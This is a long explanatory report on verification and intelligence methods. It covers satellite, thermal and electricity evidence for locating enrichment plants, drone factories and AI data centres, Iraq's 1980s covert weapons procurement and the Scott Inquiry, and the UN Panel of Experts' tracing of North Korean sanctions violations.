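Satellite images are most useful for tracking construction. Analysts used them to date the start of work on the new Yongbyon building to within a week or two. Images are also good for measuring a building's size, though less exact than the published figures suggest. The Diplomat, 38 North and Beyond Parallel measured Kangson's main building at 110 by 50, 116 by 47 and 115 by 52 metres respectively, so estimates of its footprint range from about 5,450 to 5,980 square metres.

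Satellite images can also show that a plant is active, but not always what it is doing. At the older Yongbyon plant, 38 North saw vapour from the cooling units and stains spreading on the roof beside them. These showed that the air conditioning was running, but operators would probably want that whether or not the centrifuges were turning. Snow melting above the stations that feed in the uranium gas was a better sign of enrichment, because those stations need heat only when the plant is enriching.

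Analysts have to infer a building's function from comparison or other evidence. On 3 December 2026, *North Korea starts large new construction project at Yongbyon nuclear complex* (Zwirko, 2026) reported another large building going up beside the main reactor. Zwirko linked it to Kim's call for more nuclear material. That is a reasonable guess, but it relies on Kim's words and the building's location as much as on the image.

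A plant's contents are harder still to determine. Even with photographs from inside the new plant, estimates of the number of centrifuges differ by a factor of two. 38 North cites an expert who put it at about 4,600, while Open Nuclear Network's *Jaewoo Shin for VERTIC* gives about 9,184. Both estimates assume 28 cascades, but one assumes 164 centrifuges per cascade and the other 328. The IAEA could not confirm the number per cascade or how well the centrifuges work, according to Financial News' *North Korea Appears to Have Secured the Largest Nuclear Enrichment Facility* (2026).

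Interior photographs have narrowed estimates of North Korea's highly enriched uranium in a way that years of satellite images had not. Before North Korea released any interior photographs of Kangson, VERTIC, a London group that studies treaty verification, estimated that the country could have made between 280 kilograms and 2.1 tonnes by the end of 2023. VERTIC's *Understanding North Korean Uranium Enrichment* used the 2024 and 2025 photographs to narrow the range to 1.8 to 2.6 tonnes by the end of 2025. The top of the range went from more than seven times the bottom to less than one and a half times.

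Even a visitor inside an enrichment plant may not be able to tell what it is meant to produce. Hecker's hosts told him that their hall made low-enriched fuel for the new reactor. He calculated that it could produce up to 2 tonnes of low-enriched uranium a year or, with the cascades rearranged, up to 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Inspectors or instruments on the site could easily detect which it was making, but satellite images would show the same roof either way.

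## Heat, electricity and freight as evidence of a hidden plant

A busy factory and an empty one can look the same from above, but the busy one gives off heat, draws electricity and takes deliveries. Analysts can use these signs to show that a known building is in use. They are much less useful for picking out one building among thousands, especially a drone plant, which uses little power for its size.

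### How much heat reaches the roof

Nearly all the electricity a factory uses ends up as heat. Motors lose some power as heat in their windings, and friction in the machinery turns most of the rest into heat. Lamps warm whatever absorbs their light. A little energy leaves the building in charged batteries, but a plant that uses 1 megawatt has to get rid of close to 1 megawatt of heat.

Suppose this plant is in a hall of 38,000 square metres, the size of the largest at Alabuga, and all the heat leaves through the roof:

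1,000,000 W ÷ 38,000 m² ≈ 26 W/m²

Ten centimetres of light snow weighs about 10 kilograms per square metre, and melting each kilogram at 0°C takes 334,000 joules. The roof therefore has to supply 3.34 million joules per square metre, which takes about a day and a half at 26 joules a second per square metre.

Snow on a real roof usually takes longer to melt. Fans blow warm air out through vents, some heat escapes through the walls and floor, and a plant by a river can send its heat into the water. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that an underwater data centre would be hard to find in images. Cold air also cools the snow from above. At −10°C, the snow in this example would lose roughly 5 watts per square metre to the air, so it would take nearly two days to melt.

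Insulation matters more. A well-insulated roof might pass 0.25 watts per square metre for each degree of difference between inside and outside. With the hall at 18°C and the snow at 0°C, it would pass 4.5 watts per square metre. The snow would last more than eight days in mild weather, and at −10°C it wouldn't melt at all. On a thin metal roof that passed eight times as much heat, the snow would melt in about 26 hours.

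Neither result depends on how much power the machines use, as long as the hall stays at 18°C, and a gas boiler could keep it that warm with every machine switched off. A bare roof is therefore evidence of a warm, poorly insulated building. Owners can insulate the roof to hide the warmth, but the heat from the machines still has to leave, usually through vents or cooling units.

### Warm roofs at Alabuga and in Texas

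*Satellite Imagery Update on Alabuga Shahed-136 Drone Factory* (Albright, Burkhard and Cheng, 2023) examines an image from a working day in late November 2023. Snow covered every other visible building in the zone, but only a thin layer remained on the two drone halls. Workers were unlikely to have cleared such large roofs by hand, so heat from inside had probably melted the snow. Tyre tracks ran between the halls, and the car park was about two-thirds full. Snow still lay on a row of engine test cells, which Albright and colleagues had located from leaked plans, so the cells may have been idle that day.

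The thin snow on the roofs is good evidence that the halls were in use. It is weaker evidence that they were busier than neighbouring buildings, which may have had better insulation. The snow also didn't show how much the plant was producing. The plant was then making about 256 drones a month, roughly a twentieth of the figure later reported. Shahed production took up only part of one hall, but the snow was equally thin on both roofs.

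The White House had publicly identified the plant's buildings earlier that year, so nobody found them by the roof. At Kangson, too, analysts noticed the snow-free roof only after a leaked name had led them to the area.

Thermal satellites measure the infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off, so they don't need snow to reveal heat. The first commercial high-resolution thermal satellite was HotSat-1, which the British company Satellite Vu launched in 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024). Stanford researchers combined thermal images with ordinary ones and open-source research, and concluded that a dormant North Korean reactor was probably running again. But the researchers already knew where the reactor was, and a reactor gives off far more heat than most factories.

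The same company, SatVu (2025), later released a 3.5-metre-resolution thermal image of a bitcoin-mining centre in Rockdale, Texas. It shows which rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards were working and which parts of the site were dormant. At this resolution, a 38,000-square-metre hall would cover about 3,100 pixels and a 400-square-metre workshop about 33. However, the release is advertising, and Rockdale is one of the largest computing sites in the United States. The image doesn't show that the camera could tell a drone hall from a heated factory next door.

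Commercial satellites also collect more imagery than analysts can review by eye. Stanford HAI says they photograph millions of square kilometres a day at high resolution, while one analyst can review only about 100. Covering even one million would take about 10,000 analysts, so any wide search has to begin with software.

### Data centres as a test of search

Data centres offer the best modern test of such a search, because researchers know where many of them are and can check a method's results. In 2025 Joshua Clymer built a classifier to recognise data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts, which is enough to power about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. It missed all four smaller sites, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts.

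The threshold is imprecise because the sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real cut-off could be anywhere in that range. There were also only four misses, and a classifier that caught half of all small sites would miss four in a row one time in sixteen. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the threshold depends on a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better. They don't say how often the program flagged other buildings by mistake, which matters a great deal in a search.

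There is a good physical reason to expect a threshold somewhere near 10 megawatts, though. A data centre is recognisable from the air mainly by its cooling equipment, which becomes more ordinary as the site gets smaller. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison.

| Power use | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it is common | Other users with a similar steady load |
|---|---|---|---|
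| 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large buildings | Smelters, paper mills, chip factories |
| 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | Cold stores, large hospitals, telephone exchanges |
| 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings | Millions of US businesses |

A 10-megawatt data centre fits in about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. A row of towers beside a building that small therefore looks odd. A 0.1-megawatt data centre fits in a 12-metre shipping container and has nothing distinctive on the outside.

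Some large sites also lack the usual cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. That many chips would probably draw more than 10 megawatts. Epoch AI expects the design to become less viable as chips run hotter.

Finding unknown sites is harder than recognising them in a test. Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its catalogue covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent. That is much higher than the 15 per cent Koopmanschap and Barten cite from its earlier data, but Epoch's researchers usually had a lead. For example, after a newspaper reported Amazon data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county, noticed freshly cleared land and matched the buildings to an Amazon site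 in Indiana. They say they may be missing many sites below 100 megawatts, ten times Clymer's threshold.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is more pessimistic, finding ordinary satellite images poorly suited to identifying data centres from scratch. Thermal images don't remove this difficulty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests looking for buildings whose temperature barely changes through the day, because data-centre chips run constantly, but a factory working three shifts might show the same pattern.

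Once analysts have found a site, they can estimate its power use fairly well. Epoch AI estimates a data centre's power from the number and size of its cooling fans. For one Google building in Omaha, it calculated that seven towers provided 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. It thinks its estimates of the power used for computing are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. But the method depends on identifying the equipment correctly. When the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, their estimate was 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

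Nearly all this evidence comes from owners who did not try to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a site with 100,000 H100s would be difficult to hide, but that nobody could rule out a hidden one with full confidence.

### Why a drone plant is harder to find

A data centre that draws 10 megawatts in 2,000 square metres uses 5,000 watts per square metre. The estimate based on Alabuga's electricity supply was that a plant making 10,000 drones a year draws about 8 megawatts, which is probably too high. With its support buildings, such a plant would have about 38,000 square metres of floor, so it would use at most about 210 watts per square metre. The data centre uses at least 24 times as much power per square metre as that plant, and about 190 times as much as the 1-megawatt hall in the snow calculation.

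The drone plant's eight megawatts is below the level at which Clymer's classifier had a perfect record. The plant would also be harder to recognise than a data centre using the same power, because a cooling tower stands out beside a 2,000-square-metre building but not beside one of 38,000. If the builders divided the work among 70 workshops, as Fire Point's experience suggests they could, each would use only about 110 kilowatts, placing it in the bottom row of the table with millions of ordinary businesses.

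A drone plant also doesn't need the long rows of backup generators that help analysts identify data centres. The Federation of American Scientists advises analysts that a large building with only lorries or loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. This is sensible advice for finding data centres, but an analyst who followed it when looking for a drone plant would mistake the plant for a warehouse.

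Some stages of production give off more heat than assembly. Ovens that harden composite parts might show up as a warm patch on a thermal image. But boatbuilders and makers of wind-turbine blades use such ovens too, and a covert manufacturer that bought finished airframes wouldn't need them.

Automation probably wouldn't change a plant's electricity demand much. If each robot drew 500 watts, replacing 1,000 workers with as many robots would add half a megawatt. The computers running them could be in a data centre hundreds of kilometres away, perhaps one that the company operates openly. Robots may also tolerate a colder hall than people do, so less heat could escape through the roof, although some glues and resins need warmth to set.

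Hidden AI chips are also easier to trace because only a few companies make them. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the United States and China could together locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Most of the chips are in data centres too large to hide easily, and the sellers' customer records could lead to the rest. Small motors, batteries and airframes come from far more suppliers, so investigators who missed a drone workshop on satellite images would find it harder to trace through sales records.

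### Electricity records and private generators

Electricity companies know how much power their large customers use, often hour by hour. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest looking for a high load that barely changes between day and night. This would flag data centres, but also cryptocurrency mines. They cite a US government count of 137 such mines in the country, some using up to 500 megawatts. Industrial users with steady loads would cause more false alarms. The method could also miss a drone factory, because its power use might rise and fall with its shifts, as at other factories.

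The records are more useful for checking a cover story. An owner who says a building is a warehouse will find it hard to explain why it draws 8 megawatts. The same load would be easy to explain if the owner said the building made farm drones, because making them would use about as much power as making military ones.

Access to a utility's records depends on who wants them. A regulator or the police may be able to demand them under domestic law, whereas a foreign intelligence service would need the utility's cooperation or have to steal them. Journalists can rarely get a private customer's meter readings. If the builder is a head of state, the government may order the utility to keep quiet.

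Permits are often easier to get. Many US local governments publish air-quality permits online, and Epoch AI uses these to find the number and capacity of a site's backup generators. But the name on the permit may not reveal who is behind the site. Cleanview sells data on energy projects, and its *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* says developers use obscure holding companies for as long as possible, giving the example of Wildcat LLC, which belonged to Meta.

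Electricity records can reveal a plant that looks ordinary in overhead imagery. But both kinds of evidence weaken as a site gets smaller, so combining them helps less when production is spread across small workshops.

A builder can avoid drawing power from a utility by generating it on site, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider a relatively straightforward way to evade power monitoring at any scale. But large generators are visible from the air. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Elon Musk's company xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. Opponents could arrange the flight because they knew the address. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from that October showed 12.

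Generating power on site adds heat and fuel deliveries. At 40 per cent efficiency, a generator producing 8 megawatts of electricity also gives off 12 megawatts of waste heat, much of it in hot exhaust. If it ran on diesel, it would burn roughly 48,000 litres a day, or one to two tanker loads. Analysts might notice the exhaust stacks or the tankers, but more and more legitimate companies also generate their own power. A workshop that needed only 110 kilowatts would attract much less attention, because it could run on the kind of trailer-mounted generator that building contractors hire.

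### Lorries, containers, car parks and rail

Investigators can count lorries in sharp commercial satellite images, but a plant making 10,000 Shaheds a year would need only one or two a day, and an image captures only a moment. If two lorries each spent an hour at the loading dock during a ten-hour working day, a single image taken during working hours would have about a 19 per cent chance of showing at least one. The images that cover most of the world daily have 3-metre pixels, so a long lorry appears only about five pixels long and one wide.

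Haulage firms and road-toll operators have fuller records, which the police or tax authorities may be able to demand but a foreign analyst usually can't. Even an analyst with every record would struggle to pick out two lorries a day, since busy distribution centres handle hundreds. Shipping containers are no more distinctive, because the same steel box could hold furniture, motors or finished drones. Customs officers can open containers that cross a border, but they rarely inspect domestic shipments.

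Cars show that people are at work, but little else. The Federation of American Scientists says vehicles alone aren't a significant sign of activity at a data centre, because they show only that staff are probably there. The two-thirds-full car park at Alabuga was more informative because Albright and colleagues already knew what the halls made. A highly automated drone plant would have few cars, but that wouldn't distinguish it from a data centre, cold store or automated warehouse.

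Rail is more useful for finding heavy industry. Sidings are easy to see from above, and railway companies keep records of the wagons they deliver. But a single wagon can carry about 60 tonnes, or ten days' worth of drone parts, so a plant of this size could easily do without a siding, and an analyst could infer nothing from its absence.

Comparing deliveries with shipments may reveal more. An ordinary factory sends out most of the weight it takes in, apart from waste. Plotters storing 10,000 drones would take in 2,000 tonnes of parts and send out almost nothing. A year of haulage records might show this imbalance, though a single image would not. The plotters could avoid it by moving finished drones to a warehouse owned by another company, which would make the shipments look like ordinary sales.

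## Purchase and export records: Iraq's missile and supergun programmes in the 1980s

A factory that reveals little from the air still has to buy machines, metal and parts. In the 1980s Iraq bought much of the equipment for its long-range missiles and guns from Western companies, so the evidence was in Western files. By 1988, officials in London and Washington had good reason to suspect several of these purchases, but they let many go ahead.

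### The paper trail

Procurement analysis uses an organisation's purchases to work out what it is making. Analysts concentrate on goods that the organisation can't make itself. An order gives the goods' specification, an export licence names the buyer and the stated use, and shipping papers give a destination. A payment may be traceable to whoever is really behind the purchase. A buyer who lies in one of these records has to make the others match.

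Payments can be especially revealing. The Los Angeles Times article *Iraq Used American-Built Plant to Develop A-Arms* describes a carbide-tool factory that a small Alabama firm, XYZ Options, was building near Baghdad, supposedly for commercial products. The Atlanta branch of an Italian state bank, Banca Nazionale del Lavoro, financed it until August 1989, when federal agents raided the branch and seized records of $5 billion in concealed loans to Iraq. After the raid, XYZ sent its invoices to the Iraqi embassy in Washington, an unusual payer for a commercial factory.

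Most of what Iraq bought was dual-use, so analysts had to look for a specification or a combination of goods that made sense only for a weapon. The Wisconsin Project's *Licensing Mass Destruction*, a study of US export licences for Iraq from 1985 to 1990, gives two examples. In 1989 Iraq tried to buy four industrial furnaces, saying it would make artificial limbs for people wounded in its war with Iran. US officials said the four together would have made a superb production line for missile and atomic bomb parts. The same year, Iraq tried to buy time-delay relays that would work at 350,000 feet (about 107 kilometres), saying they were for "heavy industrial use". Such relays can separate the stages of a missile in flight.

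In both cases the seller warned officials. The furnace maker told the US Commerce Department that one furnace could aid a nuclear programme, and the department replied that the furnace needed no licence. The White House blocked the sale only after someone outside the government alerted the Pentagon in June 1990. The man handling the relay order said he had told officials that "they're not putting tractors 350,000 feet in the air". They answered that a stated civilian use was enough.

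Some buyers did little to hide the military purpose of their orders. Two export applications from December 1987 listed Nassr, a state company that bought equipment for Iraq's Scud missiles, as the customer for machine tools and lasers. The stated use was military repair work, including on "rocketcases". The US Commerce Department approved both applications within about two months.

### Condor II

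Iraq began developing the Condor II missile with Egypt and Argentina in 1984 or 1985. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Badr-2000 Project 395 Condor II*, the missile was to carry 350 kilograms about 1,000 kilometres. Argentina would develop the production site, Egypt would obtain the technology and Iraq would pay. NTI, an American group that works on nuclear dangers, puts Iraq's share at just over three-quarters of the cost, or more than $3 billion. About 20 firms and over 150 West European engineers contributed. This arrangement scattered the records, so someone who saw only Egypt's purchases might not have realised that Iraq was paying for them.

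In the summer of 1988 US authorities arrested Abdel Kader Helmy in California for illegally transferring Condor technology to Egypt. Iraq was already unhappy with the project's slow progress, and late that year it ended its contracts with the supplier government. It then dealt directly with many of the same companies through a state body, the Technical Corps for Special Projects. More equipment arrived in 1989 and 1990, so the arrest had not shut down the network. But UN inspectors later concluded that Iraq had never produced a complete missile. FAS attributes the slow progress partly to the need to buy technology covertly, which suggests even badly enforced controls delayed the work.

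The United States enforced its export controls badly. The Wisconsin Project says that a letter describing Sa'ad 16, Iraq's largest missile research site, reportedly reached the Commerce Department with licence applications in 1985. The letter listed 78 laboratories, including some for testing fuel mixtures and developing navigation equipment. In November 1986 the Pentagon told the department that intelligence linked the site to missile development. Early in 1989 the CIA called the export agencies to a meeting on Iraq, but the Commerce Department refused to attend because its "judgment might be contaminated". The department approved tracking equipment for Sa'ad 16 as late as June 1989.

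### Project Babylon

Gerald Bull, a Canadian artillery designer who ran the Space Research Corporation in Brussels, was designing a supergun for Iraq under the name Project Babylon. FAS gives the barrel length as 156 metres (512 feet) and says the gun could have fired a 600-kilogram projectile 1,000 kilometres. Bull planned to build the barrel in segments, which could pass as industrial pipes. Iraq used a petrochemical project as cover and had components made in England, Spain, the Netherlands and Switzerland.

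In June 1988 Walter Somers, an English forge, asked the Department of Trade and Industry (DTI) whether it needed licences to export metal tubes to Bull's company. In July Sheffield Forgemasters asked about tubes for Iraq, supposedly for making polyethylene. Nicholas Ridley, the trade secretary, later told Parliament that the DTI had decided neither firm needed a licence (Hansard, *HC Deb 18 April 1990 vol 170 cc1425-32*, 1990). The tubes therefore had no export licence, one of the usual records of a purchase.

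Walter Somers had doubts about the order. Its member of Parliament, Sir Hal Miller, later said he had repeatedly told the government that Iraq's specifications for the piping did not match its supposed use, according to *US Ambassador (London) telegram to Secretary of State Baker (Iraqi supergun affair)*. A note dated 5 July 1988 in the files of MI5, the domestic security service, records that a firm had reported Bull's company for refusing to say who the customer was or what the tubes were for, according to The Independent's *'Unbelievable' project and the SIS failure*. A Ministry of Defence scientist, Bill Weir, thought the tubes might be pressure vessels or gun barrels, or less probably nuclear equipment. His suspicion was technically sound, but gun barrels were only one of the possibilities he considered.

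The correct identification came from an informant. *Chance and friendship led to discovery of Iraqi supergun* (Blackhurst, 1995) describes how Paul Grecian, an arms dealer with Iraqi customers, told a detective he knew through a rugby club about the project in September 1989. Grecian said the gun would have a range of 600 miles, and a month later named Bull as the project's coordinator. On 5 December the foreign intelligence service, MI6, reported in its weekly digest that Iraq was in the early stages of developing an ultra-long-range gun. Margaret Thatcher, then prime minister, saw the digest.

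An unknown gunman murdered Bull in Brussels on 22 March 1990. On 10 April customs officers detained eight steel tubes at Teesport, in north-east England, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 21 November 1995 vol 267 cc68-9W* (1995). The seizure came 21 months after the MI5 note and seven months after Grecian's tip. By then Bull had built and tested a 40-metre prototype in Iraq. UN teams later destroyed a smaller gun but found only components of the full-sized one, so the seizure, though late, was probably still useful.

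A single purchase can reveal very little about a larger design. *Iraqi long-range missile plan used UK technology* (Foster, 1992) describes Bull's shopping list for Project Bird, a missile made from clusters of up to eight Scuds. The list named more than 20 possible British suppliers, none of whom would have known what the parts were for. In February 1990, Bull's company sent Iraq documents setting out the missile's technical goals, and Western intelligence services intercepted them two days later. An analyst would have learned far more from those documents than from any of the suppliers' order books. Foster found no evidence that the orders went ahead, although a former manager of Project Babylon said that Bull's company had completed contracts.

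### Matrix Churchill

Iraq also bought a supplier. In October 1987 a company it secretly controlled took over a struggling toolmaker in Coventry, soon renamed Matrix Churchill, and its sales office in Ohio. The chairman was Safa al-Habobi, who led Iraq's secret buying effort, but Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks' *Matrix Churchill Group* says the company presented its new owners as European and Middle Eastern investors. The firm made computer-controlled machine tools, which have many civilian uses, and its licence applications described the Iraqi work as civilian. By 1989 Iraq accounted for about a quarter of the firm's annual sales of £40 million.

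Iraq's ownership of the British firm Matrix Churchill was poorly hidden. The Texas Observer (1992) reprints a congressman's account of a memo about a proposed truck factory, in which an employee of the American manufacturer Eaton noted that the Iraqi government owned 75 per cent of Matrix Churchill. Governments knew much more, because two of the firm's senior managers, Mark Gutteridge and Paul Henderson, were informants for British intelligence.

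*100 damning criticisms by Scott that MPs must consider today* (Blackhurst, Cooper and Hellier, 1996) notes that British intelligence reports of 30 November 1987, less than six weeks after the takeover, contained firm evidence that Iraq wanted the machine tools to make munitions. Smith's *CIA Knew Of British Iraq Deal* reports that the CIA began circulating British information about the company to American policymakers that December. By June 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times, US intelligence agencies had warned senior officials that the Ohio company was a front for Iraqi arms buying. Customs agents closed its office only in September 1990, a month after Iraq invaded Kuwait, according to a newspaper report quoted by SourceWatch. That was 15 months after the June 1989 warning and 33 months after the CIA's first reports.

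The Ohio office, which had arranged the XYZ Options deal, kept working in the meantime. In spring 1989, the Alabama firm's president gave a CIA officer the factory's blueprints. The Commerce Department refused a licence for one precision grinder, but investigators believe Iraq got such a grinder from a foreign company. The factory was nearly complete when Iraq invaded Kuwait, and UN inspectors later found it inside Iraq's main nuclear weapons complex.

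A change of buyer could also make the records harder to follow. In February 1990 the US State Department warned nine countries that Nassr was seeking glass-fibre technology for missiles and uranium enrichment. Nassr had already signed a contract for a glass-fibre plant through the Ohio office, but Iraq had since changed the buyer to the Technical Corps for Special Projects, which had taken over Condor II. The Corps gave its address as a post office box at the industry ministry. About three months after the warning, the US Commerce Department decided that the technology needed no licence. It may not have connected the purchase with the warning, or it may have thought this grade of fibre too weak to be a concern.

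### What the Scott Inquiry found

British prosecutors charged three Matrix Churchill executives with deceiving export officials, but the trial collapsed in November 1992 when the defence showed that the government had known what the machines were for. The government then appointed a judge, Sir Richard Scott, to investigate the exports. He published his report in February 1996, after taking evidence from 268 witnesses.

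Part of his explanation was that different departments had different facts. The DTI and the Ministry of Defence both handled the Walter Somers enquiry, but only the DTI handled the one from Forgemasters, according to the John Major Archive's *PMQT Written Answers* (1990). The DTI made no written record of what Miller and Walter Somers had told it, so its licensing officials could not connect the two orders, which were for the same gun. Scott also criticised officials for failing to use the existing system for sharing such warnings. He concluded that the failure "went further than mere muddle".

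Reports also lost detail before they reached the people who needed them. Ministers learned of the supergun from summaries that did not mention British companies, so the summaries gave no sign that an English forge was involved. The Cabinet Office's *Improvements in Intelligence Handling* (1996) acknowledges that GCHQ, the agency that intercepts communications, supplied the names of people and organisations only on request. The Independent's *'Muddled' communications that left officials in the dark* (1996) reports Scott's finding that for some periods the responsible export licensing official could not read intelligence reports because he did not yet have security clearance.

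*Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* says Britain also approved Matrix Churchill's licences partly to protect informants and learn more about Iraq's arms industry. But HM Treasury's *Scott Clears Waldegrave of Intent to Mislead* (1996) cites Scott's finding that nobody outside the intelligence agencies knew the company had informants. If so, protecting them can't have been the ministers' motive, though it may have affected what the agencies told ministers. James Woolsey, who was about to become head of the CIA, said that intelligence officers often prefer "to watch and wait" because they might learn something more important.

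Trade was also a motive, as officials feared that British companies would lose Iraqi orders to European competitors. The government had its own money at risk too. MEED's *How the UK backed Saddam* puts the exposure of Britain's export credit agency in Iraq at £658 million in 1990. Scott found that protecting British trading interests was the "overriding and determinative reason" ministers did not tell Parliament they had relaxed their policy on sales to Iraq.

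### The officials' defence

Ridley told Parliament in April 1990 that his department had not known the tubes were for a gun until a few days earlier, and would have refused licences if it had known. He may well have believed this, since his officials had kept such poor records. But Scott found that the DTI had known in June 1988 that the Walter Somers order had "possible military implications".

Ridley also said the government had "recently" become aware of the project. Scott thought this misleading, because the intelligence services had known since at least September 1989. Nicholas Bevan, a defence official, told a parliamentary committee that four months could reasonably count as recent, and later told the inquiry that he had needed to think quickly.

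Ministers had a better defence over Matrix Churchill. Ian Lang, trade secretary when the Scott report came out, told Parliament that the junior ministers who approved the licences at issue in the trial had not seen intelligence showing their military purpose. He added that Britain had refused to sell Iraq guns or ammunition while other countries sold it fighter aircraft and missiles. Scott agreed on both points, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 15 February 1996 vol 271 cc1139-64* (1996). However, Blackhurst and colleagues also list Scott's finding that ministers had approved exports of lathes knowing that Iraq would use them to make shells. The two findings presumably concern different licences, so ignorance may excuse some of the later approvals but not all of the earlier ones.

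According to the Wisconsin Project's *Study*, the US Commerce Department defended the licensing system by saying it had decided every licence under the policies then in force and had consulted other agencies "to the extent possible". Much of this may be true, but under those policies a plausible civilian use was often enough to get a licence.

### A buyer with a lawful business at home

Purchase records are good evidence of what a buyer has and how much of it. By the end of 1992 inspectors had found 150 Matrix Churchill machine tools in Iraq and were looking for another 100, so they presumably had some idea of how many the company had sold. But they had identified only 50 of the 150 as part of the missile programme. An analyst could not have told from an order for a general-purpose lathe whether the machine was one of those 50.

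Iraq also left more records than a domestic buyer would, because its suppliers had to ask about export licences and its goods had to pass through customs. After the UN imposed an embargo in August 1990, almost any industrial shipment to Iraq was suspicious. A company buying motors and batteries in its own country needs no export licence and makes no customs declaration. Its orders, payments and delivery notes stay in private files, which nobody is likely to examine without a reason.

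Such a company could also point to its real civilian products when asked the questions that Bull's firm avoided. It could take over the supplier openly, whereas Iraq took over Matrix Churchill covertly, and the orders would become transfers within one company. Imported chips would still leave customs records, but these would match the company's ordinary business.

Explosives would still stand out, and a tax auditor might ask why the company bought far more parts than its sales required, although it could say it was building up stock. But an analyst comparing purchases with their stated use would find much less evidence than in Iraq's case, because the stated use would be true of most of the goods.

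## Sanctions investigators: the UN Panel of Experts on North Korea and its successor

Iraq's purchases left evidence in the files of many firms and governments, but few officials saw more than a small part of it. For North Korea, the UN Security Council set up a Panel of Experts to collect such evidence from many countries, investigate it and publish the results. The panel worked from 2009 until its mandate expired in April 2024, after Russia vetoed its renewal. Eleven governments have since set up a replacement outside the UN.

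### What the Panel could ask for

The UN Security Council created the Panel after North Korea's second nuclear test to monitor sanctions on the country's weapons programmes and arms trade. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*, the Secretary-General appointed its eight members, who included Russian and Chinese experts. The United Nations says their mandate was to gather and analyse information from governments and other sources, especially about violations, and to recommend improvements. They normally published two reports a year.

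The Panel had no enforcement powers, as former members Sue and Brewer explain with Oliemans in *A DPRK missile in Ukraine* (2026). The experts wrote to governments and companies, usually prompted by public sources or a tip from a state, and governments decided what to do about the findings. The Panel couldn't inspect sites in North Korea or make anyone answer its letters. At the time of its February 2017 report, it was still waiting for replies from Cambodia, Malaysia, the Marshall Islands, Mozambique and several companies (UN Panel of Experts, 2017).

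### Parts traced to their makers

To trace a part, investigators read the maker's name and serial number and ask the maker who bought it. They then ask each buyer in turn the same question until someone doesn't know or won't reply.

Debris from the long-range rocket that North Korea launched in February 2016 contained British pressure transmitters of the same model as those in a rocket launched in 2012. The UN Panel of Experts (2015) had traced the earlier transmitters to purchases through a Taiwanese company in 2006 and 2010. The maker's Chinese distributor sold the later ones to a company in Beijing, which sold them to a second company, which told the Panel that it had sold them in an electronics market and couldn't identify the buyer. The Panel had exposed the Taiwanese route only a year before the 2016 launch, so North Korea may have changed suppliers for a reason other than the exposure.

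The Panel's last investigation was much faster. A missile hit the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv on 2 January 2024, and three of the experts examined the wreckage in Kyiv that April. They estimated that the rear of the engine was 110 centimetres across, compared with 92 for the most similar Russian missile, the Iskander-M. They counted 20 bolts on the front hatch and 45 around the nozzle, similar to the arrangements in North Korean state media photographs of Kim Jong Un at a missile factory. A barometer had a handwritten Korean character on it. Numbers on the engine appeared to be dates in August and September 2023, so Russia probably fired the missile about four months after North Korea made those parts.

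The experts reported to the Council's sanctions committee on 25 April, and Reuters described a leaked copy four days later. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that documents weapons recovered from wars, had already examined the same wreckage on 11 January and published its findings that month.

Some of the missile's parts had false labels. Capacitors marked "Rnboycan" resembled those of the Japanese company Rubycon, and a manufacturer told the experts that the bearings carrying its markings were made by another firm. A counterfeit label can stop a trace at the first step, because the company it names has no record of the sale.

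### Ships followed to port

Merchant ships carry transponders that broadcast their identity and position, and a long gap in the signal is a reason for suspicion. In July 2016 the Jie Shun left North Korea for the Suez Canal with its transponder off for most of the way. The crew switched it on in busy sea lanes, where a missing signal would have attracted attention.

Egypt stopped the ship on 11 August and found about 30,000 rocket-propelled grenades, many of them unassembled, under 2,300 tonnes of iron ore. The shipping papers described the crates as pump parts and gave a hotel's address as the sender's. The Panel examined the weapons, reconstructed the voyage and traced the ship's management to people it had already named in earlier reports. It published the case in February 2017, seven months after the ship sailed.

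The Panel's final report tracked a Russian ship, the Angara. According to 38 North's *UN Panel of Experts* (2024), information from governments showed the ship moving hundreds of containers from the North Korean port of Rajin to Russia, including 300 that reached a naval facility on 12 September 2023. Trains then apparently carried the cargo to a military depot near the front in Ukraine. When the Panel published this, just under six months after the September delivery, it had strong grounds to suspect that the containers held munitions, but no direct proof.

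### Companies linked through registries

Glocom marketed its military radios openly but hid its owner. It advertised online and said it had exhibited at three arms fairs. In July 2016 an unnamed state intercepted 45 boxes of radios and accessories sent by air from China to Eritrea. Some had Glocom labels, and the makers had used North Korean cigarette packaging to stiffen the rucksacks among the accessories.

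The Panel found that Glocom was not a registered company and had no office at its listed address in Malaysia. One Malaysian firm had registered its website and another served as its contact. An invoice to a supplier led the Panel to Pan Systems in Pyongyang, which it concluded was run by North Korea's main intelligence agency. The same man appeared in Chinese company records for the sender of the radios and the sender of a shipment to Eritrea that a state had stopped in 2012, which connected the two.

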